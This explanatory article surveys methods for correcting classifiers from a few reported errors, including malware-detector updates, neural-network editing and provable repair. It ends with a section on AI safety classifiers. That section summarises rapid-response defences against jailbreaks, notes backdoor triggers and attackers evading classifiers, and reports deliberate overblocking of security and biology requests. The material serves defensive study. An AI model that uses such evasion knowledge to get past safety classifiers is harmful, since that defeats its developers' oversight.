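The researchers also tested passive-aggressive updates on expert-designed features, with both a linear model and a kernel model. A kernel replaces the product x·z with another measure of similarity, K(x, z). One common choice, the Gaussian kernel, is close to 1 for nearly identical files and falls towards 0 as they become more different, so a correction made with it would have less effect on files less like the corrected one. In the worked example, a Gaussian kernel of width 1 would clear the similar harmless file, with a score of −0.78, and would still catch the malicious file that the linear update missed, with a score of 0.55. However, the model has to store the examples it learned from, and Crammer and colleagues note that this can take a lot of memory.

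Making corrections more local is of little use if the model is inaccurate to begin with. In their slides, Raff and colleagues dismiss the weaker baselines as either "degenerate", which usually means a model gives almost every input the same answer, or too inaccurate at a low false positive rate.

A prototype network was not a workable alternative either. It stores one or more typical points for each class and assigns a new input to the class of the nearest point. One could correct a false positive by adding it as a harmless point. Raff and colleagues considered drawing a circle around each false positive, but it was unclear how large the circle should be. They also asked whether false positives should form their own class or move the centre of the existing harmless class.

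The approach has worked better with photographs. *Continual Error Correction on Low-Resource Devices* (Paramonov, Tsalikidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that lets people correct an image classifier on their phone. A server trains a large vision model and then trains a small one to imitate it. For each class, the system groups the feature vectors of the training images and stores the centre of each group. If the phone misidentifies a dish, for example, the user enters the right name, and the phone adds that image's feature vector to the stored points for the correct class without changing the network.

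The researchers measured how many earlier mistakes the system then got right, and how many of its earlier correct answers became wrong.

| Corrections ("shots") | Food photographs: mistakes fixed | Correct answers lost | Flower photographs: mistakes fixed | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.1% | 0.018% | 54.3% | 0.011% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.118% | 78.4% | 0.094% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 0.179% | 85.7% | 0.162% |

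These results would be excellent for a malware detector, but classifying food photos is easier in several respects. The food collection has 101 classes, so a new point for one dish affects only the area around it. A malware detector has two classes, both extremely varied. The 58 macro documents also lay in an area with many malicious files, and a new harmless point there could have made the detector label those files harmless too. Finally, malware authors try to fool the classifier, unlike people who photograph food.

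Stored points also take up space on the phone. When space runs out, the system has to delete a point, for example the least recently used one, and the error that point corrected may then return. A passive-aggressive update takes no additional space because it only overwrites the existing weights.

### What the corrections cost

Most of the loss in accuracy came before any corrections. At a false positive rate of about 0.1%, the production model would miss about 315 of the roughly 89,900 malicious documents in a 20% test set, while the adaptable model would miss about 37,400.

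| Model | TPR | FPR on general test data |
|---|---|---|
| Production model | 99.65% | About 0.1% |
| Adaptable model before correction | 58.35% | About 0.1% |
| Adaptable model after correction, old threshold | 28.17% | About 73 times lower |
| Adaptable model after correction, new threshold | About 58% | About 0.1% |

The corrections then reduced the TPR from 58.35% to 28.17% at the old threshold, a drop of about 30 percentage points, or slightly more than half. The paper describes this as a fall "by 48.3%", but 48.3% is the share of the previous TPR that remained. On a 20% test set, the corrected model would miss about 27,000 more malicious documents than before.

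The 73-fold fall in the FPR depends on very few documents. A 20% test set would contain about 130,000 harmless documents, so an FPR of 0.1% means about 130 false alarms, and a 73-fold fall leaves about two. With three false alarms left, the fall would have been about 43-fold, and with one, 130-fold. The corrected model clearly raised far fewer false alarms, but the exact ratio is uncertain.

The fall in both rates suggests that the update lowered the scores of many documents, both harmless and malicious. Raff and colleagues found that the AUC hardly moved, so the update did not greatly change the documents' ranking. A vendor can therefore recover the lost detections by lowering the threshold until the FPR returns to its target. In the experiment, this brought the TPR back to about 58%.

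In the worked example, the two harmless files score −1 and −0.81 after the update, and the missed malware scores −0.31. If the vendor lowers the threshold from 0 to −0.5, the detector catches the malware and still passes both harmless files, but at a threshold below −1 it would flag both again. A vendor therefore has to recheck the corrected files after recalibrating.

Customers can have their model recalibrated without sharing their documents. They send the altered model to the vendor, which tests it on its own files and sends back a new threshold. But this threshold sets the FPR for the vendor's files, and the rate at the customer's site may be quite different. If a customer never sends the model back, the old threshold stays in place and, judging by the experiment, the detector catches little more than a quarter of malicious documents.

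Even after recalibration, the customer's detector misses about 42% of malicious documents, compared with 0.35% for the production model. Almost all of the loss from the update itself could be recovered, but replacing the tree model with one that could accept such an update caused a larger loss.

Better neural networks may have narrowed that gap since 2020, but a decision-tree model still led the *EXE-Bench* ranking of Windows malware detectors in 2026.

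### How far the results apply

The experiment is good evidence that the method can quickly clear a group of similar documents, but much weaker evidence about unrelated false positives, because most of the 58 documents came from two financial tools. A model corrected on one document from a tool would naturally do better on others from the same tool. Repeating the test in 200 random orders showed that the result did not depend on which document came first, but it added no new kinds of document. A stricter test would correct the model on documents from one tool and measure its errors on documents from the other.

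The researchers split their documents at random, not by date, which may also have made the models look better than they would in use. A model could learn from documents that appeared after those in its test, which a vendor's model can never do. *Avast-CTU Public CAPE Dataset* (2022) reports a similar problem in a related task, sorting malware into families. With a random split, one model had an average accuracy well above 95%, but its researchers considered this misleading because the model could rely on features that would not remain useful over time. They recommend training on older files and testing on newer ones. They trained their own baseline on 37,512 samples from before August 2019 and tested it on 11,464 later ones.

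A random split can also put two versions of the same document on opposite sides, particularly with Office files, which people often copy and edit. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) guarded against a similar problem with Windows programs. It split malicious files by the date they were first seen, and harmless files by software component so that all versions of a program stayed together. Raff and colleagues' figures of 99.65% and 58.35% might both be lower under such rules, though it is hard to predict which model would lose more.

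The test-set size stated in the paper is also inconsistent with a 20% split of 1,101,407 documents, which would give about 220,000. The document counts calculated above assume a 20% split, so they are approximate, but the percentages do not depend on that assumption.

The researchers measured the TPR only on general test data, and the loss could be larger at the site where the false positives occurred. For example, an attacker might send a company that uses one of the two financial tools a malicious spreadsheet that resembles the tool's normal output. The spreadsheet's feature vector is likely to be close to those of the corrected documents, so its score would fall more than that of most malware. General test data contains few such cases. The researchers also excluded deliberate attacks on the correction process from their study.

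### Later work

No later study appears to have repeated the experiment with other documents or with another company's detector. The original paper appeared at a workshop of the 2020 IEEE International Conference on Data Mining.

Passive-aggressive learning is well established in other areas of security. *From Past to Present* (2025), a survey of methods for detecting malicious web addresses, lists it among the main online techniques and mentions a system that combines it with confidence-weighted learning, a related method. Such systems learn from a continuous stream of addresses, so their success does not show that it is safe to correct a finished model with one or two reports.

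The closest follow-up, *Stabilizing Linear Passive-Aggressive Online Learning with Weighted Reservoir Sampling* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, including Raff and Holt, 2024), deals with the method's instability and cites the malware experiment as part of its motivation. It reports that an online learner with test accuracy above 90% could lose 20 to 30 percentage points after over-correcting on the next example. Later examples usually repaired the damage, but a customer who makes only one correction has none to rely on.

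Wu and colleagues' solution uses the fact that good weights tend to last longer before the model makes another mistake. It keeps a sample of up to 64 earlier sets of weights, favouring those that lasted longest, and averages them. It needs no separate test data. The researchers tested it with the PA-II version of the update on 16 datasets, including web addresses and web spam. The best variant made accuracy more stable on 14 of them but did not significantly improve the final accuracy, probably because a large drop seldom falls on the last example.

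Averaging would be difficult to combine with immediate correction. In the worked example, the reported file scores 3 with the old weights and −1 with the new ones. With the average of the two, it scores 1, and the detector flags it again. The method also adds a set of weights to its sample only when the model makes its next mistake, so the newest correction is not yet part of the average. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their method assumes the data does not change over time. Weights that worked well for months before a software update could stay in the average after they stopped being useful.

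## Correcting errors inside a deep network

The passive-aggressive update does not change a network's earlier layers, so it cannot separate a harmless file from a malicious one when those layers give both the same feature vector.

The problem can arise even when no two files share a feature vector. Suppose a harmless file's vector lies halfway between those of two malicious files, a and b. Its score is then the average of theirs:

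w·(a + b)/2 = (w·a + w·b)/2

If both malicious files score above the threshold, so does the harmless one. The same is true of any harmless file whose vector is a weighted average of malicious files' vectors. It may therefore be impossible to clear a harmless file in the middle of a cluster of malware without missing some of the malware around it.

Engineers can test for this before they edit anything. They list the verdicts that must hold and look for final-layer weights that satisfy all of them. Every condition is a linear inequality, so this is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. If no such weights exist, they have to change an earlier layer, add something to the network or accept a missed detection.

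### Small changes in weights, large changes in verdicts

The obvious way to edit an earlier layer is to look for the smallest change in its weights that corrects the error. Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, give a counterexample to the idea that such a change must be harmless. Their network has two inputs, a and b, two hidden neurons and two outputs, and the class with the higher output wins. The printed numbers do not produce the described result, but they do if one transposes the second weight matrix and changes the second input from (100, 20) to (100, 2). The network then computes

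h₁ = max(0, 0.2a + b + 0.2)

h₂ = max(0, 0.01a + b − 0.11)

y₀ = 0.5h₁ + 2h₂ − 0.2

y₁ = h₁ − h₂ − 1

Raising a single weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects the first input and breaks the second.

| Input | Correct class | y₀ and y₁ before | y₀ and y₁ after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (9, 0) | 0 | 0.80 and 1.00 (wrong) | 0.94 and 0.93 (right) |
| (100, 2) | 1 | 16.68 and 18.31 (right) | 18.68 and 17.31 (wrong) |

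The network multiplies the changed weight by a, so the edit adds 0.09 to the second neuron's input when a is 9 and 1 when a is 100.

Corrections can severely reduce a classifier's accuracy. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, tested digit classifiers that Goldberger and colleagues had corrected with minimal changes to the output layer. A single correction reduced accuracy from 96.8% to 87.5%, and 25 corrections reduced it to 6.7%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

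Majd and colleagues include the original training examples in the calculation and minimise the error on them while enforcing the correction. This requires data that a customer will not have. Correcting hidden layers also requires an on/off variable for each affected neuron and example, which makes the problem much harder to solve. One of their demonstrations used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each.

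### Measuring an edit

Let f be the network before an edit and f′ the network after it, and let xₑ be the reported input, with correct label yₑ. Researchers mainly look for three properties:

- Reliability: f′(xₑ) = yₑ, so the edit corrects the reported error.
- Locality: f′(x) = f(x) for unrelated inputs x.
- Generality: f′(x′) = yₑ for inputs x′ that are equivalent to the reported one.

*Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) defines reliability, locality, and efficiency in time and memory. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) also requires generality. It combines generality with reliability in a measure called edit success, which is the average accuracy on the reported input and its equivalents.

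Researchers measure locality in several ways. Sinitsin and colleagues use the share of unrelated inputs whose label changes, whereas Mitchell and colleagues compare predicted probabilities before and after the edit, which also captures changes in confidence. Many papers report drawdown, the loss of accuracy on unrelated inputs, which can hide many changes because corrections offset new errors. If an edit changes 95 of 1,000 verdicts, making 50 correct ones wrong and 45 wrong ones right, the drawdown is only 0.5 percentage points.

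An edit's generality score depends on which inputs the tester counts as equivalent to the corrected one. Researchers use paraphrases for a question. The next version is a reasonable choice for a program, but adding other programs built with the same compiler would probably lower the same edit's score.

### Training a network to accept edits

Sinitsin and colleagues prepare a network for corrections while they train it. At each training step they choose an image, assign it a random label and treat that label as a correction to make. They adjust a temporary copy of the weights by up to ten steps of gradient descent until the copy gives the new label. Then they measure how well the edit worked and how much it changed the predictions for other images, and they train the original weights to improve both:

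total loss = ordinary loss + c₁ × edit loss + c₂ × locality loss

Training for editability was tested on ResNet-18, an image classifier, with 1,000 separate edits. The best ordinary editing method caused a drawdown of 1.77%. Training for editability reduced this to 0.86% and left the test error almost unchanged, at 6.31% compared with 6.3%. Putting more weight on locality reduced the drawdown further, to 0.65%, but raised the test error to 7.19%. All the edits succeeded, though ten editing steps are not guaranteed to be enough.

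Training took about 2.5 times as long, and a vendor has to do it before shipping the model. The experiment also didn't test whether a correction fixes similar errors, since most of the "corrections" were random wrong labels with no similar errors to fix.

Mitchell and colleagues' method, MEND, works on a model that nobody has prepared. It trains small additional networks to convert an ordinary gradient into a better edit. A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights, which is far too many for a small network to process directly. For one example, however, the gradient is the product of two lists of 10,000 numbers, the layer's inputs u and the error signals δ at its outputs. MEND's networks turn these into two new lists, ũ and δ̃, and the edited weights are

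W′ = W − α·δ̃·ũᵀ

where α is a learned step size. During training, the editor networks practise on a correction, a rephrased version of it and an unrelated input, so they learn generality as well as locality. Training them takes less than a day on one graphics processor, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. But MEND guarantees nothing about an individual edit, and because its editor networks learn from the original weights, they become less effective as corrections accumulate.

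In the most recent work, a language model edits the classifier's weights. Ropinski and Kranz (2026), in *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, gave GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and three open-weight models tools to read an image classifier's weights, change them and test the result, without gradient descent. For each correction of an existing error, the language model could test its changes on eight images that needed a new label and 64 whose labels had to stay the same. It could see how the classifier responded to the images but not the images themselves.

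In a pilot study, more than 90% of Opus's changes were to the final layer. Ropinski and Kranz therefore trained classifiers whose earlier layers make final-layer edits work well. Their procedure, Edit-Ready Training, repeatedly simulates such an edit by shifting the final-layer weights along the difference between the average feature vector of the images to relabel and that of the images to leave alone. It then trains the whole network so that the edit also works on new images of the same kind and doesn't change how other images are classified.

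Edit-Ready Training helped most where ordinary networks were hard to edit. In one test, the language models had to stop a ResNet-50 from confusing two of 30 classes. Ropinski and Kranz gave each edit a net score, which weighs success on new images against side effects. Astra averaged 0.46 on ordinary networks and 0.79 on networks prepared with Edit-Ready Training, while Opus averaged 0.44 and 0.74. In four of the nine settings, ordinary networks were already easy to edit and Edit-Ready Training added little. Each combination of editor, setting and training method had only about eight requests, so the averages are uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a vendor could avoid many deep edits by training the earlier layers with later corrections in mind.

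### Rewriting a rule from a few images

Some errors have a cause that an engineer can identify, such as snow on a road. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, adapted a method that Bau and colleagues had developed for image generators. To help a classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads, they proceeded as follows:

1. They took a photograph of a police van, marked the road and replaced it with snow.
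2. They recorded a chosen layer's input for the snowy road (the "key") and its output for the original road (the "value").
3. They changed the layer's weights so that the snow key produced the road value.

Many weight changes would do this. The method restricts itself to the form

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹d)ᵀ

where d is the main direction among the snow keys, C summarises the keys that the layer receives from other images, and the software calculates Λ. In a linear layer, the output for another key k changes by Λ(dᵀC⁻¹k). The factor C⁻¹ keeps this small in directions that are common in other images, which helps protect the classifier's other verdicts.

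The edit used one artificial image of a police van, but it also reduced errors on real photographs of other vehicles in snow, while fine-tuning (further training) on the same image did not. Santurkar and colleagues also checked 246 test images that contained snow. After the edit, accuracy on these fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct images. In a second test, a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it made a classifier label household objects as iPods. One edit corrected all these errors. Fine-tuning corrected many of them with the right settings, but it typically made other predictions less accurate.

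A larger test used artificial changes to many kinds of object, such as wooden wheels on cars. With three example images from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points, whereas fine-tuning usually caused more errors in those classes than it corrected. For both methods, the researchers considered only settings that reduced overall accuracy by no more than 0.25%, so the test does not show how much an edit would reduce accuracy without that limit.

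The method gives no guarantee for other inputs, and someone has to know what caused the error. In the malware example, an engineer might compile one program with both a familiar and an unfamiliar compiler and use the two files as a pair, but there appears to be no published test of this. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) describes a broader edit that changes the rules for a whole class. This could suit a classifier with hundreds of classes, but a malware detector has only two, and changing the whole "harmless" class to clear one accounting tool would be excessive.

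### Protecting known verdicts

Engineers can also restrict an edit to directions that a set of known examples does not use. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, did this with medical image classifiers. They first found the layers with the most influence on an error by adding noise to the image and restoring one layer's activity at a time. They then chose up to 500 correctly classified training images as "anchors" and collected the layer's inputs for them in a matrix K₀. The edit uses a projection P that satisfies

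ΔW·P·K₀ = 0

The edited layer therefore gives the same output for the anchor inputs as before, within a small numerical tolerance. A formula gives the update directly, without the original images, so a vendor could ship the necessary summary with its model and let customers make the edit themselves.

In the hardest test, the researchers tried to correct eight errors made by a classifier that graded liver fibrosis. Fine-tuning fixed all eight but reduced accuracy on other cases by 56.74 percentage points. X-Edit also fixed all eight and lost 4.25 points, or six of the 141 test cases. Full retraining lost 1.42 points but fixed only four errors. On skin images, X-Edit fixed 92 of 93 errors and lost 1 point, while fine-tuning lost 4.04.

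The guarantee covers the anchors but not new patients, which is why accuracy still fell. Liu and colleagues also counted fixes only on the images they had used for the edit, so their results do not show whether the edited model would classify similar new images correctly.

### Repairs with a proof

Provable repair guarantees to correct every listed error. This is hard in the many networks that use ReLU neurons, which pass on a positive input and output zero for a negative one. Changing a weight in an early layer alters the values that neurons pass on and may also switch neurons on or off. The effect on the output is then no longer linear, so finding the smallest repair becomes impractical.

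In *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) separate these two effects by making two copies of the network. The first, the activation channel, keeps its old weights and determines which neurons are on. The second, the value channel, uses that on/off pattern with its own weights to produce the final output. Engineers change one layer of the value channel. Since the pattern stays the same, the output depends linearly on that layer's weights, so engineers can find the repair by solving a linear programme.

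In their small example, a network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The first output should lie between −1 and −0.8, and the second between −0.2 and 0. If Δ₂, Δ₃ and Δ₄ are the changes to three weights in the first layer, the conditions are

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

The total change is smallest when Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ ≈ 1.13 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. For a classifier, the conditions instead require the correct class to have the highest output.

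The method either finds the smallest repair in the chosen layer or proves that none exists there. Sotoudeh and Thakur tested it on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, using up to 752 photographs that such networks often misclassify. The method corrected all of them in under nine minutes, with a drawdown of 1.1 to 5.3 percentage points in the best layer for each test. Fine-tuning also corrected them all, but with a drawdown of 8.2 to 15.4 points. The photographs shared no pattern that a repair could generalise to, so this test did not measure generality.

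A second experiment did, using a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters that recognised only 19.5% of digits in artificial fog. The researchers required correct answers at every point along 100 lines, each running from a clear image to its foggy version and so covering infinitely many intermediate amounts of fog. Repairing the last layer raised accuracy on new foggy digits to 65.5%, with a drawdown of 5.9 points. Fine-tuning with a good learning rate raised it to 79.5%, with a drawdown of 3.2 points, but fine-tuning with a poor one lost 31.4 points. Provable repair therefore avoids the risk of a poor learning rate, but it is not necessarily better than well-tuned fine-tuning.

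The two channels also double the number of parameters, and the repaired model is no longer an ordinary network. Later researchers developed repairs that preserve the original architecture. Others have applied provable repair to different goals, such as fairness in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

The choice of layer matters greatly, but there is no general rule for it. In SqueezeNet, repairs to early layers caused the most damage. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,350 parameters, only repairs to the last layer could satisfy the conditions. The last-layer repair corrected 94.69% of 5,466 similar errors and broke none of 5,466 correct answers. *DeepProv* (2025), by contrast, changes particularly the early layers, guided by a graph of how each input passes through the network, and reports a negligible effect on ordinary accuracy. Its main goal was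 to resist deliberately misleading inputs, which may explain part of the difference.

### A patch for one region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights alone and adds a small network that is active only near the error. In a ReLU network, all inputs that switch on the same neurons form a linear region, within which the output is a simple linear function. REASSURE builds its patch in three steps:

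1. It finds the region A that contains the error.
2. It finds the smallest linear correction p(x) that makes the output right throughout A.
3. It builds a "support network" g(x), which equals 1 inside A and falls quickly to 0 outside.

The patch combines them:

h(x) = max(0, p(x) + K·g(x) − K) − max(0, −p(x) + K·g(x) − K)

where K is at least as large as p(x) can get in either direction. Inside the region, g is 1, the two K terms cancel and the patch adds exactly p(x). Where g is 0, both parts are 0 and the patch adds nothing.

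In one of Fu and Li's examples, the output must stay between 0 and 2, but the network gives 2.6 for the input (0.9, 0.9). The correction for the region containing this input is p(x) = −½x₁ − ½x₂, which lowers the output to 1.7.

REASSURE always finds a patch if the desired output is possible, and the patch leaves regions that do not border A unchanged. If the support network is steep enough, the patch also cannot make a correct neighbouring region wrong. In a small collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters, each patch added 66 parameters on average. Patch size grows with the number of inputs and the number of boundaries around the region, so patches can be much larger for large networks.

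For a modified AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li therefore attached the patch to a late hidden layer, so that it acts on a region of feature vectors instead of a region of images. Correcting 50 errors this way reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%. Accuracy was 68.9% after Sotoudeh and Thakur's method was applied to the last layer.

### Added neurons and run-time patches

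Huang, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer-Patcher*, add one neuron for each classification error to a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The neuron sits in the last feed-forward layer. If q is the layer's input, the new output is

new output = old output + a·v, with a = Act(q·k + b)

Here Act is a function similar to ReLU, k and b determine which inputs activate the neuron, and v determines how it changes the output. Training adjusts k, b and v to correct the error and to keep the neuron inactive on up to 40,000 stored inputs from other examples. The original weights do not change.

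On a fact-checking classifier with 110 million parameters, one correction took 7.1 seconds. In runs with about 60 errors, the method corrected every error, gave the right answer for 82% of paraphrases and kept the original test accuracy. These results are empirical, and the neuron could still activate on an input unlike the stored ones.

*AtPatch* (Weng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's computation while it runs. A transformer computes an attention map, a table of how strongly each part of an input influences the others. The researchers found that some errors come from excessive attention to one part, such as a backdoor trigger (a pattern that an attacker has trained the model to respond to). A separate detector flags suspicious columns in the map. AtPatch replaces these with average values from normal inputs, rescales the other columns so that each row still adds up to 1, and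 lets the model continue. If the detector flags nothing, the model's output is unchanged.

The original attacks succeeded at least 97% of the time. AtPatch reduced this to 0.46% on average and lowered accuracy by an average of 0.1%. One older method that removes neurons and retrains the model lowered accuracy by an average of 15.2%. But the three image collections in this test were small and simple, and the detector needs training on examples of the defect. AtPatch would probably not help with a false positive caused by many ordinary features of a file, because no single part of the input would stand out.

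### Why a confined fix can miss the next case

A patch that affects almost no other inputs may also fail to correct similar errors. Fu and Li's results on handwritten digits show this, though they did not present them that way. They corrected errors from a test set of 10,000 images and then measured accuracy on the same set. The original network scored 98.0%. Correcting 100 images should raise accuracy by 1 percentage point even if the fix helps no other image.

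| Images corrected | Gain from those images alone | Actual gain with REASSURE | Actual gain with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| 20 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |

REASSURE corrected the listed images and, on balance, almost no others, so it worked much like a list of exceptions. In some tests, retraining fixed about 20 additional images.

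This happens because the regions are small. The digit network has 512 hidden neurons, and two images belong to the same region only if they activate exactly the same neurons. A slightly different version of a digit can easily switch one neuron on or off and fall outside the patched region. The same would probably happen with a new version of an accounting document. Attaching the patch to a later layer makes it more likely to cover similar inputs, since different versions of a document may have similar feature vectors. Fu and Li did not measure how often this works.

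Huang and colleagues measured the trade-off by training their added neurons with and without the penalty for activating on stored examples. Fine-tuning provides a comparison.

| Method | Paraphrases corrected | Share of original test accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|
| Added neurons with the penalty | 82% | 100% |
| Added neurons without the penalty | 94% | 84.4% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 74% | 99.4% |

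Without the penalty, the neurons corrected more paraphrases but also activated on unrelated inputs, and the classifier's accuracy fell from about 77% to 65%. Fine-tuning did worse on both generality and locality than the added neurons with the penalty, so a better method can improve both. Whichever method engineers choose, they still have to decide how widely each correction should apply.

For a malware detector, that decision also depends on whether a broad correction would make it label malicious imitations of the reported file as harmless. The usual tests of generality would not reveal this, because they contain only inputs that should receive the corrected label. Engineers would need to check that the edited detector still catches a separate set of malicious files that closely resemble the harmless ones.

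## Correcting AI safety classifiers from a few reported cases

Companies that run large AI models have the same problem as anti-malware vendors, in that users keep finding inputs that a released classifier gets wrong. They usually respond by correcting the safety classifier that screens the model's traffic rather than by editing the model itself.

Such a correction changes only the classifier, which normally runs on the company's own servers. A new version therefore takes effect for every user at once, even if it is faulty, and no customer's copy can diverge from the shared one. Some corrections make the classifier flag more requests after somebody has found a way past it, while others make it flag fewer after it has blocked too many harmless ones. Exceptions for exact inputs help little in either case, because people can word the same request in many ways.

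These classifiers now need little enough computing to check all traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, describes a system that uses a fortieth of the computing of the researchers' baseline and refuses 0.05% of production traffic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 describes a similar two-stage system. A probe reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes on anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A second classifier, itself a language model, examines that traffic, and the system uses both results to determine whether to block the conversation.

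### Learning from one example of each attack

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers had mostly tried to build defences that would withstand every jailbreak, and attackers had broken several of them within hours of release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed watching for successful attacks and adapting quickly to each new type. They tested the idea as follows:

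1. They took one successful example of each of six known types of attack.
2. A language model wrote about 1,000 variants of each example, in the same style but with other harmful requests.
3. They trained a defence on the variants, together with harmless requests from WildChat, a public collection of questions that people had put to ChatGPT.
4. They attacked again, using new examples of the same types and altered versions that the defence had never seen.

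The researchers compared five defences on three language models, including GPT-4o. The most successful was an input classifier fine-tuned from Llama Guard 2, a model with 8 billion parameters. After training it, they reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged. Raff and colleagues recalibrated their malware detector in the same way, which prevents a classifier from appearing to improve merely by flagging more inputs overall.

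| Defence | What the developer changes | Same attack types | Altered attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | The input classifier's weights | Success fell more than 240-fold | Success fell more than 15-fold, the best result |
| Text patterns | A list of patterns, written by a language model, that block matching requests | Success fell more than 15-fold | Much less effective |
| Classifier on embeddings | A new linear classifier that uses another model's feature vectors | Success fell | Much less effective |
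| Examples in the prompt | The five most similar known attacks, shown to the input classifier | Success fell | Lost less of its effect than the two methods above |
| Defensive suffix | Text added to each user's request | Success fell | Sometimes more effective than on the same types |

For the fine-tuned classifier, the update reduced successful attacks by an average of 99.6% for attacks of the same types and 93.6% for altered ones. Of the five, the classifier on embeddings is the most similar to the final-layer correction in the malware experiment. Its weakness on altered attacks suggests that, for text, changing the earlier layers is worth the extra work.

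Much of the improvement came from the generated variants. Without them, attacks of both kinds succeeded against the fine-tuned classifier 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. In the test without variants, the researchers repeated the single example until the training set was equally large, so the gain came from variety rather than more training. The variants therefore make the correction more general than a patch for one exact input. They also roughly halved attack success against the text patterns and the classifier on embeddings. The defensive suffix did better than fine-tuning without variants, but adding them hardly improved it. Using a stronger model to write the variants cut attack success against the fine-tuned classifier by about another 40%, though the improvement was not steady from one model size to the next.

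All five methods increased refusals of harmless requests, and fine-tuning added the fewest. Fine-tuning probably adds more in practice than this test measured, because the harmless requests for training and testing both came from WildChat, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier partly adapted to that collection. They also used a version of WildChat with inappropriate content filtered out, so it probably contained few of the borderline requests that a stricter classifier is most likely to flag by mistake.

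The method also needs somebody to notice the first successful attack. The experiment assumes that the developer can do this after the user has received the harmful answer, for instance through slow human review. The method works best where a single failure does little damage and an attacker needs many exchanges to cause serious harm. If one answer could be catastrophic, the correction comes too late. Attackers who know how the developer generates variants might also design new attacks to avoid them, a possibility the researchers left for later study.

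### Wide blocking at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with cautious classifiers, largely because a single answer could be catastrophic. The classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which is using a model's answers to train a competing one. At launch, Anthropic said it had deliberately made them cautious and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. They stopped most requests about biology and chemistry.

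That 5% of sessions can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of requests in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, because a session may contain many requests. If a classifier flags 0.1% of requests at random, it will trigger at least once in about 5% of sessions with 50 requests each. Still, a classifier that blocks most of biology clearly blocks a wider range of requests than the earlier system.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the deliberate overblocking a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores every harmful request at least 0.8. A threshold of 0.8 catches them all, until an attacker finds a wording that lowers the score by 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, the attacker has to lower it by more than 0.3. But the lower threshold also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. A developer can widen the margin by lowering the threshold or by teaching the classifier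 broader rules. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The company also reduced what each false alarm costs. When a classifier flagged a request, the user received a notice and an answer from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, instead of a refusal. The effect of such a fallback on the right threshold follows from a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful request and F the cost of flagging a harmless one. Flagging is the better choice when p·M is greater than (1 − p)·F, that is, when

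p > F / (F + M)

If missing a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the developer should flag any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a weaker model answers flagged requests instead, and this makes a false alarm only a fifth as bad, the threshold drops to about 0.02%. This fallback therefore justifies flagging more requests, as long as the weaker model is safe for them. In Anthropic's cybersecurity capability tests, the classifiers flagged requests so consistently that Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 offered attackers nothing extra.

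### Complaints and reasons

Users who work in the blocked subjects complained. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force security team: "It rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related." She said that even reading a blog post triggered a rejection. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, found that a request to "write secure code" was also rejected. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some sessions stopped mid-task.

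These complaints are compatible with an overall rate below 5% because the false alarms fell mainly on a few groups. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist might see one for nearly every question.

Even with a fallback, a task can fail. In the benchmark results accompanying Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5 scored zero on tasks in two tests of computer use and business workflows whenever its safeguards intervened.

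Anthropic gives two main reasons for accepting these drawbacks. Its tests indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon capabilities they could not find elsewhere, and legitimate and dangerous work in biology can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, involves growing the pathogen. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative to a very broad classifier was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while research on a narrower classifier continued.

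The blogger thezvi accepts much of this argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, though he was annoyed that he could not ask Fable about its own system card. He argues that without the wide margin, users would have had Opus for all of their requests instead of 5% of them. That is persuasive for most users, but it offers little to the biologist, who got Opus either way. Still, the biologist lost nothing in the launch, because Opus remained available as before.

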